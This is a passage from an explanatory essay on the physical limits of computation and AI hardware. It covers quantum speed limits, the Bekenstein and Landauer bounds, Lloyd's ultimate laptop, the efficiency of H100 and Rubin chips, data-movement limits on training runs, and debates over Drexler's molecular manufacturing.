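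According to *Quantum Speed Limits for General Physical Processes* (2014), the bound applies to a pure state, one specified as fully as quantum mechanics allows, under forces that don't change over time. Deriving a limit on computing from it also requires assuming that each logical operation moves the computer to a distinct state.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. As *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* recounts, he combined Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel with the uncertainty relation between energy and time. For a mass m, the limit is usually written as mc²/h, where c is the speed of light, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. The limit assumes all the mass is available as energy for signalling. Critics said he had misread the uncertainty relation, but *Black holes and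 information theory* notes that others have reached the bound in different ways, including from a limit on entropy.

### Whether a computer could evade the speed limit

The assumption that each operation needs a distinct state is false in general. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer with a built-in clock, a row of quantum bits that records which step the program has reached. The clock starts in a wave packet, a combination of many clock readings, that is about as wide as a whole program of G operations. Idle steps before and after the program make room for the packet. As the packet moves along the row, the computer carries out all G operations but passes through only about three distinct states, however large G is, because the packet overlaps so much with its recent positions. The time of each operation is very uncertain, but these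 uncertainties are linked, so the operations still happen in the right order.

Jordan's argument undermines the claim that energy alone limits computing speed. Margolus and Levitin's theorem still holds, since it concerns distinct states, but the number of operations per distinct state has no fixed maximum.

This does not mean that anyone could build an arbitrarily fast computer. In Jordan's basic design, if the forces between the quantum bits stay at a fixed strength, a longer program lowers the speed by a factor of G and the energy by a factor of G², so the slower computer does more operations per second for each joule. To speed it up at constant energy, the forces must grow stronger as G increases. Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this and whether the computer could tolerate noise. In the simplest version, the clock also needs about one extra quantum bit for every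 operation in the program.

*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still presents the bound as a limit on logical operations. It adds that quantum computers reach the bound if E means the energy of the interactions that carry out the operations. That reading is easier to defend because Jordan's faster designs need stronger interactions.

Jordan expects other physical assumptions, such as the speed of light and a limit on how densely quantum bits can be packed, to restore a limit on computing speed. In a typical solid, for example, neighbouring atoms are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, and light takes 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between them. If each operation involves two atoms and takes at least that long, a kilogram containing 10²⁵ atoms can perform at most about 10⁴³ operations a second.

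### Memory in a given space

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on the entropy, and so the information, of any object with a given size and energy. For an object of radius R, the number of bits I satisfies

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

where ħ is h/2π and E is now the total energy, including mass. This comes to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius. A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so it can hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

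Adding energy to an object raises the maximum information it can hold only until the object collapses into a black hole. At that point the limit depends on surface area, and Jordan puts it at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre.

The Bekenstein bound limits entropy, and whether it also limits information depends on what counts as information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested this by calculating how much a sender could communicate to a receiver. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. "Zero-bits", a weaker resource than quantum bits, generally did not, unless the restrictions applied to the sender as well as the receiver. This exception hardly affects forecasts about AI, which concern ordinary memory.

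### The one-kilogram "ultimate laptop"

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied these laws to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed that all its mass is available as energy, so E = mc² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. At 4E/h it performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. (Margolus and Levitin's rate for a long series of states would halve this.)

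Lloyd calculated the memory limit from the greatest entropy that a litre with this much energy could have, treating its contents as light. The energy fixes the temperature at 5.87 × 10⁸ K. For light, entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. That is about 11 orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound for the same mass and volume, so the bound is very loose for anything much less dense than a black hole.

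Each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, or several billion times in the time light takes to cross the computer. Like a Jupiter brain, the computer would therefore suit only work that splits into many independent parts.

Lloyd himself raises the most serious problems. The computer must remove its errors, and the fastest way is to radiate them from its surface. At this temperature, the surface can carry away enough information only if fewer than about one operation in 10¹⁰ causes an error. Even then, 4 × 10²⁶ watts must flow through the machine, slightly more than the total output of the Sun. The computer would have to replace all its energy, including the energy in its mass, in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that it would need to run below the maximum speed.

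There is also no known way to control matter in this state, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Designers of quantum computers keep energies and temperatures low to control the parts. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that a further quantum effect would lower Lloyd's maximum speed by three orders of magnitude for parallel work and nine for serial work.

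Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful for checking forecasts. If a kilogram stored a bit on each of 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and each bit changed 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. It would avoid the extreme temperature, but reading just 10²³ of its bits one after another, at 10¹² bits a second, would take more than 3,000 years. Even the 10⁴⁰ figure depends on controlling every atom, and it leaves out the problems of supplying power and removing heat.

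### Which forecasts these laws exclude

No physical quantity of computation can grow to infinity by a finite date. A finite space can hold only finite memory, and a computer of finite size and energy could run infinitely fast only with infinitely strong interactions or infinitely dense parts. A computer also cannot erase bits faster than its power supply allows at the Landauer limit, although a forecaster can avoid this constraint by specifying reversible hardware and accepting its trade-offs.

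Steady exponential growth would also reach these limits sooner than their size might suggest. Grok 4's training run averaged about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second over 100 days. If each FLOP takes 1,000 logical operations, that is 6 × 10²² operations a second. The whole mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's maximum speed, would perform 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second. If physical computation keeps growing at its recent rate of about 3.75 times a year, then in about 92 years a single training run would need more than that. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the assumed operations per FLOP would shift the date by only about five years, so the present trend still could not continue for a century.

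None of this rules out superintelligence or makes it unlikely. The earlier estimate for the human brain was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 25 orders of magnitude higher. At that speed, a kilogram would complete a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in about ten nanoseconds, again assuming 1,000 logical operations per FLOP. These laws also don't limit how much better an algorithm can use each operation.

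Because these margins are so large, the laws are almost useless for predicting the next few decades. A millionfold improvement by 2040 and no improvement at all are both consistent with them. Lloyd calculated that it would take about 250 years of Moore's law to get from the laptops of his time to his ultimate laptop, and he thought the law was highly unlikely to last that long. The Landauer limit is much closer, but engineering problems could stop conventional chips from improving well before they reach it.

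## Checking what real chips can reach

Davidson and colleagues measure the room for better chips in FLOP per joule. Their ceiling comes from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to 10 erasures per FLOP to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They put today's chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, lower by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

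### Checking the figure for today's chips

The figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule is close to what a 2026 data sheet implies. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, which together perform up to 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit FLOP a second, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the whole site. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists a single chip's power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which gives 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the chip alone. With these figures the gap is 6.5 to 6.6 OOMs.

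The answer depends heavily on the number format, because shorter numbers need simpler circuits. The table compares Rubin with NVIDIA's 2022 H100, which draws 700 watts. All figures are peak rates, in trillions of FLOP per joule.

| Number format | H100 chip | Rubin chip | Rubin data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7–2.2 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit | 2.9 | 7.6–9.7 | 7 |
| 4-bit (training) | not supported | 15–19 | 14 |

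In about four years, efficiency roughly tripled at 8 bits but rose by only 20 to 60% at 16 bits. Comparing Rubin's 4-bit figure with the H100's 16-bit figure would show more than a tenfold gain, but most of it would come from the shorter format. Real workloads also fall well short of peak efficiency. Grok 4's training run averaged about 0.45 trillion FLOP per joule, counting the energy used for cooling and other overheads, which is a third of the H100's 16-bit peak.

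### How many bits a FLOP erases

The other half of the calculation, 10 erasures per FLOP, is much weaker. It counts only the difference between the information entering and leaving the circuit, but an ordinary circuit also loses information at most of its internal gates. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, made of at least 300 transistors. (CMOS is the standard way of building logic from transistors.) If about a tenth of the transistors switch in each operation, there are 30 switches per operation. Control circuits and other overheads increase the number, so Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit FLOP.

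The number of switches in a simple multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit FLOP would take four times as many switches as a 4-bit one, or 120 to 12,000. If each switch erased one bit at the Landauer limit, the ceiling would fall from 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule to between 2.5 × 10¹⁶ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸. The original ceiling assumes 10 erasures per FLOP, and a chip could reach that only by doing the intermediate steps without erasing bits, which would make it largely a reversible computer.

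Reliable switches also need more energy than the Landauer limit. Heat makes the charge in a transistor fluctuate, and the chance that a fluctuation carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 GHz, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, its transistors switch about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second in total. To keep such errors to one a day, the barrier has to be about 55 kT, or 80 times the Landauer limit.

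Ho and colleagues assume that each switch uses 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 10 to 350 times the limit. At 120 to 12,000 switches per FLOP, this leaves room to improve on today's 10¹³ FLOP per joule by 0.9 to 4.4 OOMs, before counting the energy lost in wires. Conventional logic at room temperature therefore cannot reach the published 6.5 OOMs, even with perfect transistors.

### Where the energy goes

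Today's chips are far from these limits partly because they use so much energy to move data. The table gives typical energy use in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), from Ho and colleagues. The Landauer limit is 0.000003 femtojoules.

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor during one switch | 0.001 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 150 |
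| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes 80,000 femtojoules, as much as 530 operations on it. Chips can keep the energy used for fetching manageable only if they use each number many times before discarding it. At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, an H100 that reads memory at its full speed of 3.35 terabytes a second uses 134 of its 700 watts on reading. Rubin's memory is more than six times as fast and would use 880 watts at the same energy per bit, so memory makers have to keep cutting that energy.

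Wires waste energy because a chip has to charge them to send a signal. The energy is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors help because they sit closer together and need shorter wires, but the charge needed per centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy by a factor of 12. Transistors also leak current even when they are switched off, and below about 0.2 volts, circuits become so slow that they lose more energy to this leakage than they save.

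Leakage once looked like the greater problem. A chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts while idle if they leaked as much as an older type of transistor. Chipmakers turned to FinFETs, transistors whose control electrode wraps around a raised channel and shuts off the current far more completely. The same calculation gives a hundredth of a watt with the leakage that Ho and colleagues cite for a low-leakage FinFET.

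Better cooling would save little power. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site has 2,500 watts for each Rubin chip, and the chip uses 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Even if cooling, networking and every other processor used no power, the site would become at most 1.4 times as efficient. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, water at 45 °C cools the Rubin equipment. Water that warm can usually release its heat to the outside air without refrigeration.

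### The room left in present transistor technology

Ho and colleagues, two of them at Epoch AI and one at both Epoch AI and MIT, combined the costs of switching and wiring into one estimate:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches (and of wires charged), c the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, and V the voltage. The calculation was repeated many times, each time with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each quantity. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. 16-bit operations need larger circuits, so dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of 5, so the possible improvement over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

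That was the position in 2023, and Davidson and colleagues based their estimate of 2 OOMs for the present paradigm on it. The same ceiling is still about 2 OOMs above Rubin in each format, by a factor of 130 to 170 at 16 bits, 120 to 155 at 8 bits, and 240 to 310 at 4 bits. The factor differs between formats because real chips don't follow the assumed square law. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

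Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of AI chips. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, and a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 58. AI could shorten these times by speeding up chip research, but anyone who forecasts the full gain in chip efficiency within a few years needs to explain how it would happen that fast.

Even if energy efficiency reached its ceiling, cheaper manufacturing could still lower the price of computation considerably, until electricity became the main cost. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, while running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity.

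### Hardware that loses less energy

The 207-fold estimate doesn't cover reversible hardware. An ordinary gate wastes energy because it charges its wires suddenly. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V from a fixed supply turns ½CV² into heat, and discharging it to ground turns the stored ½CV² into heat as well. Adiabatic circuits raise the supply voltage gradually. If the wire has resistance R and the rise takes a time T much longer than RC, the loss is only about (RC/T) × CV². When T is 50 times RC, charging wastes a twenty-fifth as much energy as it does with a fixed supply, and the charge can be returned to the supply afterwards.

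Such a circuit runs more slowly and needs its signals to arrive on a shared schedule, which Ho and colleagues expect would require a substantial redesign of the devices. A demonstration that measures only the logic's energy use can exaggerate the benefit, because the power supply also loses energy and the memory uses as much as before. If logic accounts for half of a system's energy use, a 25-fold saving in logic lowers the total by 48%.

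Other designs reduce the distance data has to travel. The Groq 3 LPU, a chip that runs alongside Rubin, keeps its working data in about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, which it can read at 80 terabytes a second, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. Rubin reads its external memory at 22 terabytes a second but has 288 gigabytes of it. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would fit in the memory of two Rubin chips or 1,000 Groq chips. The extra speed therefore requires much more silicon, and the added traffic between chips reduces any energy savings within them.

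### Why many chips do not act as one

The combined FLOP of a million chips is the work they could do if each always had the data it needed. The main operation in training is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, each paired with an addition, but the chip has to move only 3n² numbers, so larger matrices give it more work for each number it moves. An H100 can do 299 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte, so with 8-bit numbers it stays busy only if n is at least about 900. For Rubin, the ratio is about 400, and n has to be nearly 1,200. Splitting a fixed job among more chips leaves each with smaller matrices, and eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

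Data moves more slowly the farther it has to go. According to Hashrate Index, each Rubin chip can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with other chips in its rack, but only 0.2 with chips in other racks. The 72 chips in a rack can "behave as a single accelerator", in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, but chips spread across a hundred racks can't. Google's TPUv7 processors are linked at high speed in larger groups, of 256 to 9,216 chips according to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*.

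Even with unlimited bandwidth, some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law describes the result. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among N chips and the rest must run in sequence, the speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 99.9% of a job can be divided among chips, a thousand chips finish it 500 times as fast as one chip, and 100,000 chips finish it 990 times as fast. No number of chips can make it 1,000 times as fast. The same law applies to the earlier example of a research project that could not double its speed because AI could do only half the work.

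### How large a training run can get

Training involves two sequences whose steps must run one after another. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one below. The model also has to process a batch of text and adjust its parameters before it can start on the next batch. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses these sequences to estimate the largest training run that could finish in three months.

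Their absolute limit comes from latency, the delay before a result is available however little data it contains. They assume about 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication, half for starting the operation and half for communication. A model with 100 blocks of two layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence for each batch, 200 forwards and 200 backwards, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is enough time for at most 2.2 billion steps, so at 4 million tokens (pieces of words) per batch, the model could train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter then gives 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters and a total of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, beyond which additional chips would not help.

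Well before that point, chips would start to sit idle because data could not move fast enough. For H100 systems with ordinary network links, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this threshold at about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. This limit is softer because a larger cluster would still train faster, but less efficiently. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest runs would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 and 10³¹ in 2031.

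The newer Rubin racks appear to have raised the lower threshold, which depended on H100s working in groups of eight with much slower links between the groups. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that faster links could raise it to about 10³⁰ FLOP, where latency becomes the limit. With the published figures for a 72-chip Rubin rack at 16 bits, their formula gives a bandwidth threshold of about 6 × 10³¹, well above the 3 × 10³⁰ at which latency begins to leave chips idle. The formula is accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, because small changes in its inputs have large effects. Even so, a forecast that reaches 10²⁹ FLOP no longer conflicts with the lower threshold.

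Latency is harder to improve. A tenfold cut would allow a run 100 times as large, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could cut latency further. The other options are to change the model or how it is trained. Wider models with fewer layers would need fewer sequential steps for each parameter update, though nobody knows how far designers can take this before performance suffers. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but beyond some size the extra accuracy helps little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute. Other researchers have reported something closer to the cube root, which would allow much larger runs.

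These limits apply to a single training run. A company can run a million copies of a finished model, or thousands of small experiments, on groups of chips that exchange little data with each other. Limits on data movement could therefore stop individual models from growing while the number of AI systems doing research kept rising.

### Dettmers's argument that hardware rules out runaway progress

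In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers argues from the physics of chips that AI cannot improve itself without limit. Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods of running models with low-precision numbers. He says that computation has become efficient but moving data has not, and that memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He adds that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources, and that exponential improvements in chips offset this growth in AI for years.

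Dettmers believes this period is over. In his view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that can each be added only once, such as faster memory and 16-, 8- and then 4-bit numbers. He expected rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027, and scaling to last one or two more years. A superintelligence would face the same limits, he argues, so it could fill gaps in what AI can do but not set off runaway growth.

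Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego and is a vice-president at the computing company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the operations their chips could perform, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Existing models were also trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest clusters. Fu and Dettmers debated the question in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed data movement and Fu stressed the performance developers leave unused.

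Both can be right, since waiting for data is one reason chips stand idle. Better software can recover some of that time. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* describes programs that combine calculation with communication so that processors don't have to wait. But raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply training performance by five and could happen only once. Fu's point rules out an immediate limit, but it doesn't show that growth can continue for long.

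Rubin's specifications support Dettmers's argument about number formats. Its efficiency at 16 bits is at most 1.6 times the H100's, and most of the larger gains rely on shorter numbers. Designers can halve 4-bit numbers only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. Rubin also does more arithmetic than the H100 for each byte it can move, as Dettmers would expect. Part of its higher speed comes from using more power. Sun reports a power draw of up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's previous main chip, the B200. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as that generation in 4-bit training, but only about twice as efficient.

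The same hardware is evidence against Dettmers's stronger claim that chips "will no longer improve meaningfully". Efficiency at 8 bits, a format the H100 already had, has about tripled, which keeps pace with the 2.7-year doubling time. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), memory bandwidth is 2.74 times that of the previous generation, though Dettmers did allow for better memory. His claim about cost also conflicts with the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, although shorter number formats may explain part of that growth.

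Dettmers's conclusion doesn't follow from a limit on chips alone. Even if chips stopped improving, AI could still find better algorithms to run on them, and companies could build more of them. On algorithms, Dettmers claims that the transformer, the design behind current language models, is close to physically optimal. He supports this with a general argument about how it moves information, not with a measurement. The transformer might suit today's chips almost perfectly and still need far more data and computation than necessary to learn a given skill. The comparison with human learning suggests that it does, by a factor of hundreds or more.

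## Judging designs that nobody has built

Forethought allows 6 orders of magnitude for better chips, but about 4 of those would need machines that exist only as calculations, such as full-sized reversible computers. Nobody can test these machines yet, so a forecast that relies on them depends on the calculations being right.

### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler calls his method for such calculations exploratory engineering. In an essay quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares it to the conceptual phase of ordinary engineering, when designers work out on paper whether a product could function. Ordinary designers then build the product, while an exploratory engineer wants to find a lower bound on what a future technology could do.

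Drexler's standard example is the rocket. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large one, but physicists understood propulsion well. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his analysis of space travel in 1903. A rocket's gain in speed is

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel, and m₁ is its mass without. If the exhaust leaves at 4 km/s, a rocket that is 90% fuel gains 9.2 km/s. A low orbit takes about 7.8 km/s, plus an allowance for gravity and air resistance. Anyone could have done this calculation in 1903, but it gave no hint that the first satellite would fly in 1957.

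Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, explains how to keep such a design reliable. Designers avoid poorly understood physical effects, choose parts whose behaviour they can calculate with confidence, even if other parts would be easier to make, and leave wide safety margins. For example, heat constantly jostles small parts, so Drexler typically wants an energy barrier of more than 50 kT between a part's correct position and a wrong one. If each vibration counts as an attempt to cross the barrier, then by the same formula as for transistor errors, a part that vibrates 10¹³ times a second would slip past a 50 kT barrier about once in 16 years and a 65 kT barrier about once in 50 million years.

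The Landauer limit caps the energy efficiency of every computer that erases bits, including those nobody has thought of. A sound design sets a lower bound on what is possible by showing that at least one machine can reach a certain level below that cap. This conclusion fails if an essential part would not work and has no substitute. A design that depends on 20 independent calculations, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of working as drawn.

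The method also can't predict when a design will be built. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler's description of the method's subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". Engineers can calculate how a molecular machine will behave, but timetables "can only be guessed at", according to Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*.

### A scale for grading claimed machines

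| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not excluded by physics | No known law forbids it | Lloyd's computer that stores a bit on every atomic nucleus in a kilogram of matter |
| 2. Designed and calculated | Someone has specified the parts and worked out how they would perform | Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer |
| 3. Key parts demonstrated | The most doubtful parts work in experiments | Atom-by-atom chipmaking, after researchers placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon |
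| 4. Whole system demonstrated | At least one complete machine works | Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator |
| 5. Produced at scale | Factories make it routinely | NVIDIA's H100 chip |

Babbage's machines show how long a design can stay at one grade. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999), Babbage designed a Difference Engine in 1821 and demonstrated a working section with 2,000 parts in 1832. Historians completed a whole engine only in 1991. The Analytical Engine, which Babbage had planned in detail by 1834, is still at grade 2. Its long stay at that grade is weak evidence against the design, since electronic computers later did the same job.

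A grade should apply to a machine with a stated performance, because a slow prototype doesn't show that a fast version would work. A forecast that a grade 2 machine will be in mass production by a certain date assumes that someone will take it through three more grades by then.

### Molecular manufacturing and its computer

Molecular manufacturing is Drexler's proposal to build products by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond, which he calls mechanosynthesis. In 1981 he suggested designing proteins as the first step towards machines that could do this. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he analysed the mature technology, including the errors, the heat and the computers that would control the work. In his "nanofactory", conveyors carry molecules to tiny positioning devices that join them into parts, and larger devices assemble the parts into products.

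Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the main design figures. Each device positions molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and performs more than a million operations a second. The factory assembles a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (under three hours), and a production system can double its capital stock in the same time. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once.

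A self-replicating assembler must make very few errors. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's minimal assembler, which has about 20 million atoms and can tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations. At one operation per atom, each new assembler would average 0.2 errors, and about 82% would have none. At one error in a million operations, the average would be 20, and almost every assembler would have a fault.

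The nanofactory's computer uses "rod logic", in which knobbed rods about a nanometre wide cross at right angles. A rod's position determines whether its knob blocks the rod crossing it or lets that rod slide. These crossings act as gates, which can be combined to carry out any logical function. According to Freitas, Drexler's benchmark design has a million gates and 10,000 memory registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide, and performs about 10⁹ operations a second on 60 nanowatts, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

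These figures are consistent with the Landauer limit. Each gate releases about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, which is far below the limit and so is possible only if the gates erase no bits. The registers do erase bits, and resetting all of them in every cycle would take 29 nanowatts at the limit. The gates would take another 13 nanowatts, so a total of 60 nanowatts is plausible.

If one of these operations is equivalent to one 8-bit FLOP, the computer is roughly 2,000 times as efficient as a Rubin chip. If the design is sound, it would therefore support about half of the 6.5 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues estimate for chips. Heat would limit how densely the computers could be packed. A solid cubic centimetre of them would use about 940 kilowatts, but Drexler's cooling system for that volume would remove only about 100 kilowatts.

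Drexler chose mechanical rods because they are easier to model than electronic devices, and in exploratory engineering that matters more than performance. Freitas estimates that electronic devices might switch 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as rods, because electrons are much lighter than atoms.

### Smalley's chemical objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. He said a machine that placed atoms one by one would need many "fingers" to control them, but the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the exchange of letters that followed. Drexler answered that his machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms need no fingers to hold them because they stay bonded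 to their neighbours during a reaction.

Drexler had compared his machines to enzymes, so Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, and chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could do the work of a solvent or catalyst.

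Smalley was not persuaded. He argued that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably under mechanical control.

The argument about fingers fails against Drexler's actual proposal, but the argument about reactions is much stronger. Only experiments can show how many reactions would work. A few might still be enough if they could make every part of a nanofactory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with the microscopes used to move single atoms, told Open Philanthropy that he expected molecular manufacturing to be feasible only with a limited range of materials.

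### Jones's physical objections

The physicist Richard Jones set out more specific problems in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. One is thermal motion. A part held in place with stiffness s moves about its position by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT/s)

At room temperature, thermal motion typically displaces a part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by 0.02 nanometres. At a stiffness of 0.1, the displacement is 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Jones accepted Drexler's method of calculating this and his result that the tip of a positioning device would move by less than the width of an atom. But the supports and other parts would move too, and Jones wanted simulations of a complex machine with everything in motion.

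A reply in the online discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that probe microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. This shows that heat doesn't prevent precise positioning, but not that thousands of tiny moving parts could work together.

Surfaces are a more serious problem, because very small parts are mostly surface. Atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves, and Jones cites small diamond clusters that develop a coating like graphite. Adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond capped with hydrogen, is a counterexample from the same discussion. It stays intact even when it melts at 270 °C. But adamantane is compact, and Jones worried mainly about odd shapes with strained bonds, such as gears.

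Jones also found that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low wherever he could compare them with detailed simulations. The designs might still work at lower speeds. If friction is proportional to speed, running a machine at a tenth of the speed offsets a tenfold underestimate of the heat per operation. But Jones's finding weakens the claim that Drexler's figures are conservative.

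Finally, a nanofactory must let in raw materials but keep out water and oxygen, which would damage the machinery. Drexler cites the pumps in living cells as evidence that machines can sort molecules. Jones replies that these pumps are flexible and let some wrong molecules through, whereas a nanofactory needs a rigid pump that almost never does.

In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle called similar objections from Jones "research challenges, not showstoppers" in a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They were right that Jones had not proved the machines impossible, but the challenges concern essential parts, so the design can't rise above grade 2 until experiments resolve them. Jones wrote that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology and offer $2 million for preliminary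 studies instead.

### The 2006 review and the experiments

The US Congress asked for a review of molecular self-assembly, and the committee that carried it out chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reports that the committee found Drexler's ideas hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts. Open Philanthropy notes that the committee identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations. The committee still concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions a molecular factory would carry out, or its error rates, speed and efficiency. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee recommended funding experiments that would link to the theory.

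Part of the disagreement is about the word "buildable". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* uses it broadly for a design that someone could make given the right tools, and more narrowly for one that foreseeable extensions of current technology could produce. Drexler's calculations support only the claim that his designs are buildable in the broad sense.

Researchers had already demonstrated some of the basic operations. In 2000 one group used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In 2004 another group coated silicon with hydrogen, removed single hydrogen atoms with the same kind of tip, and introduced phosphorus atoms at the exposed sites. Freitas describes a mechanical latch, about 50 nanometres in size and similar to one of Drexler's gates, that researchers made in 1996 and operated with a microscope.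 But each experiment needed a large laboratory instrument that worked on one spot at a time.

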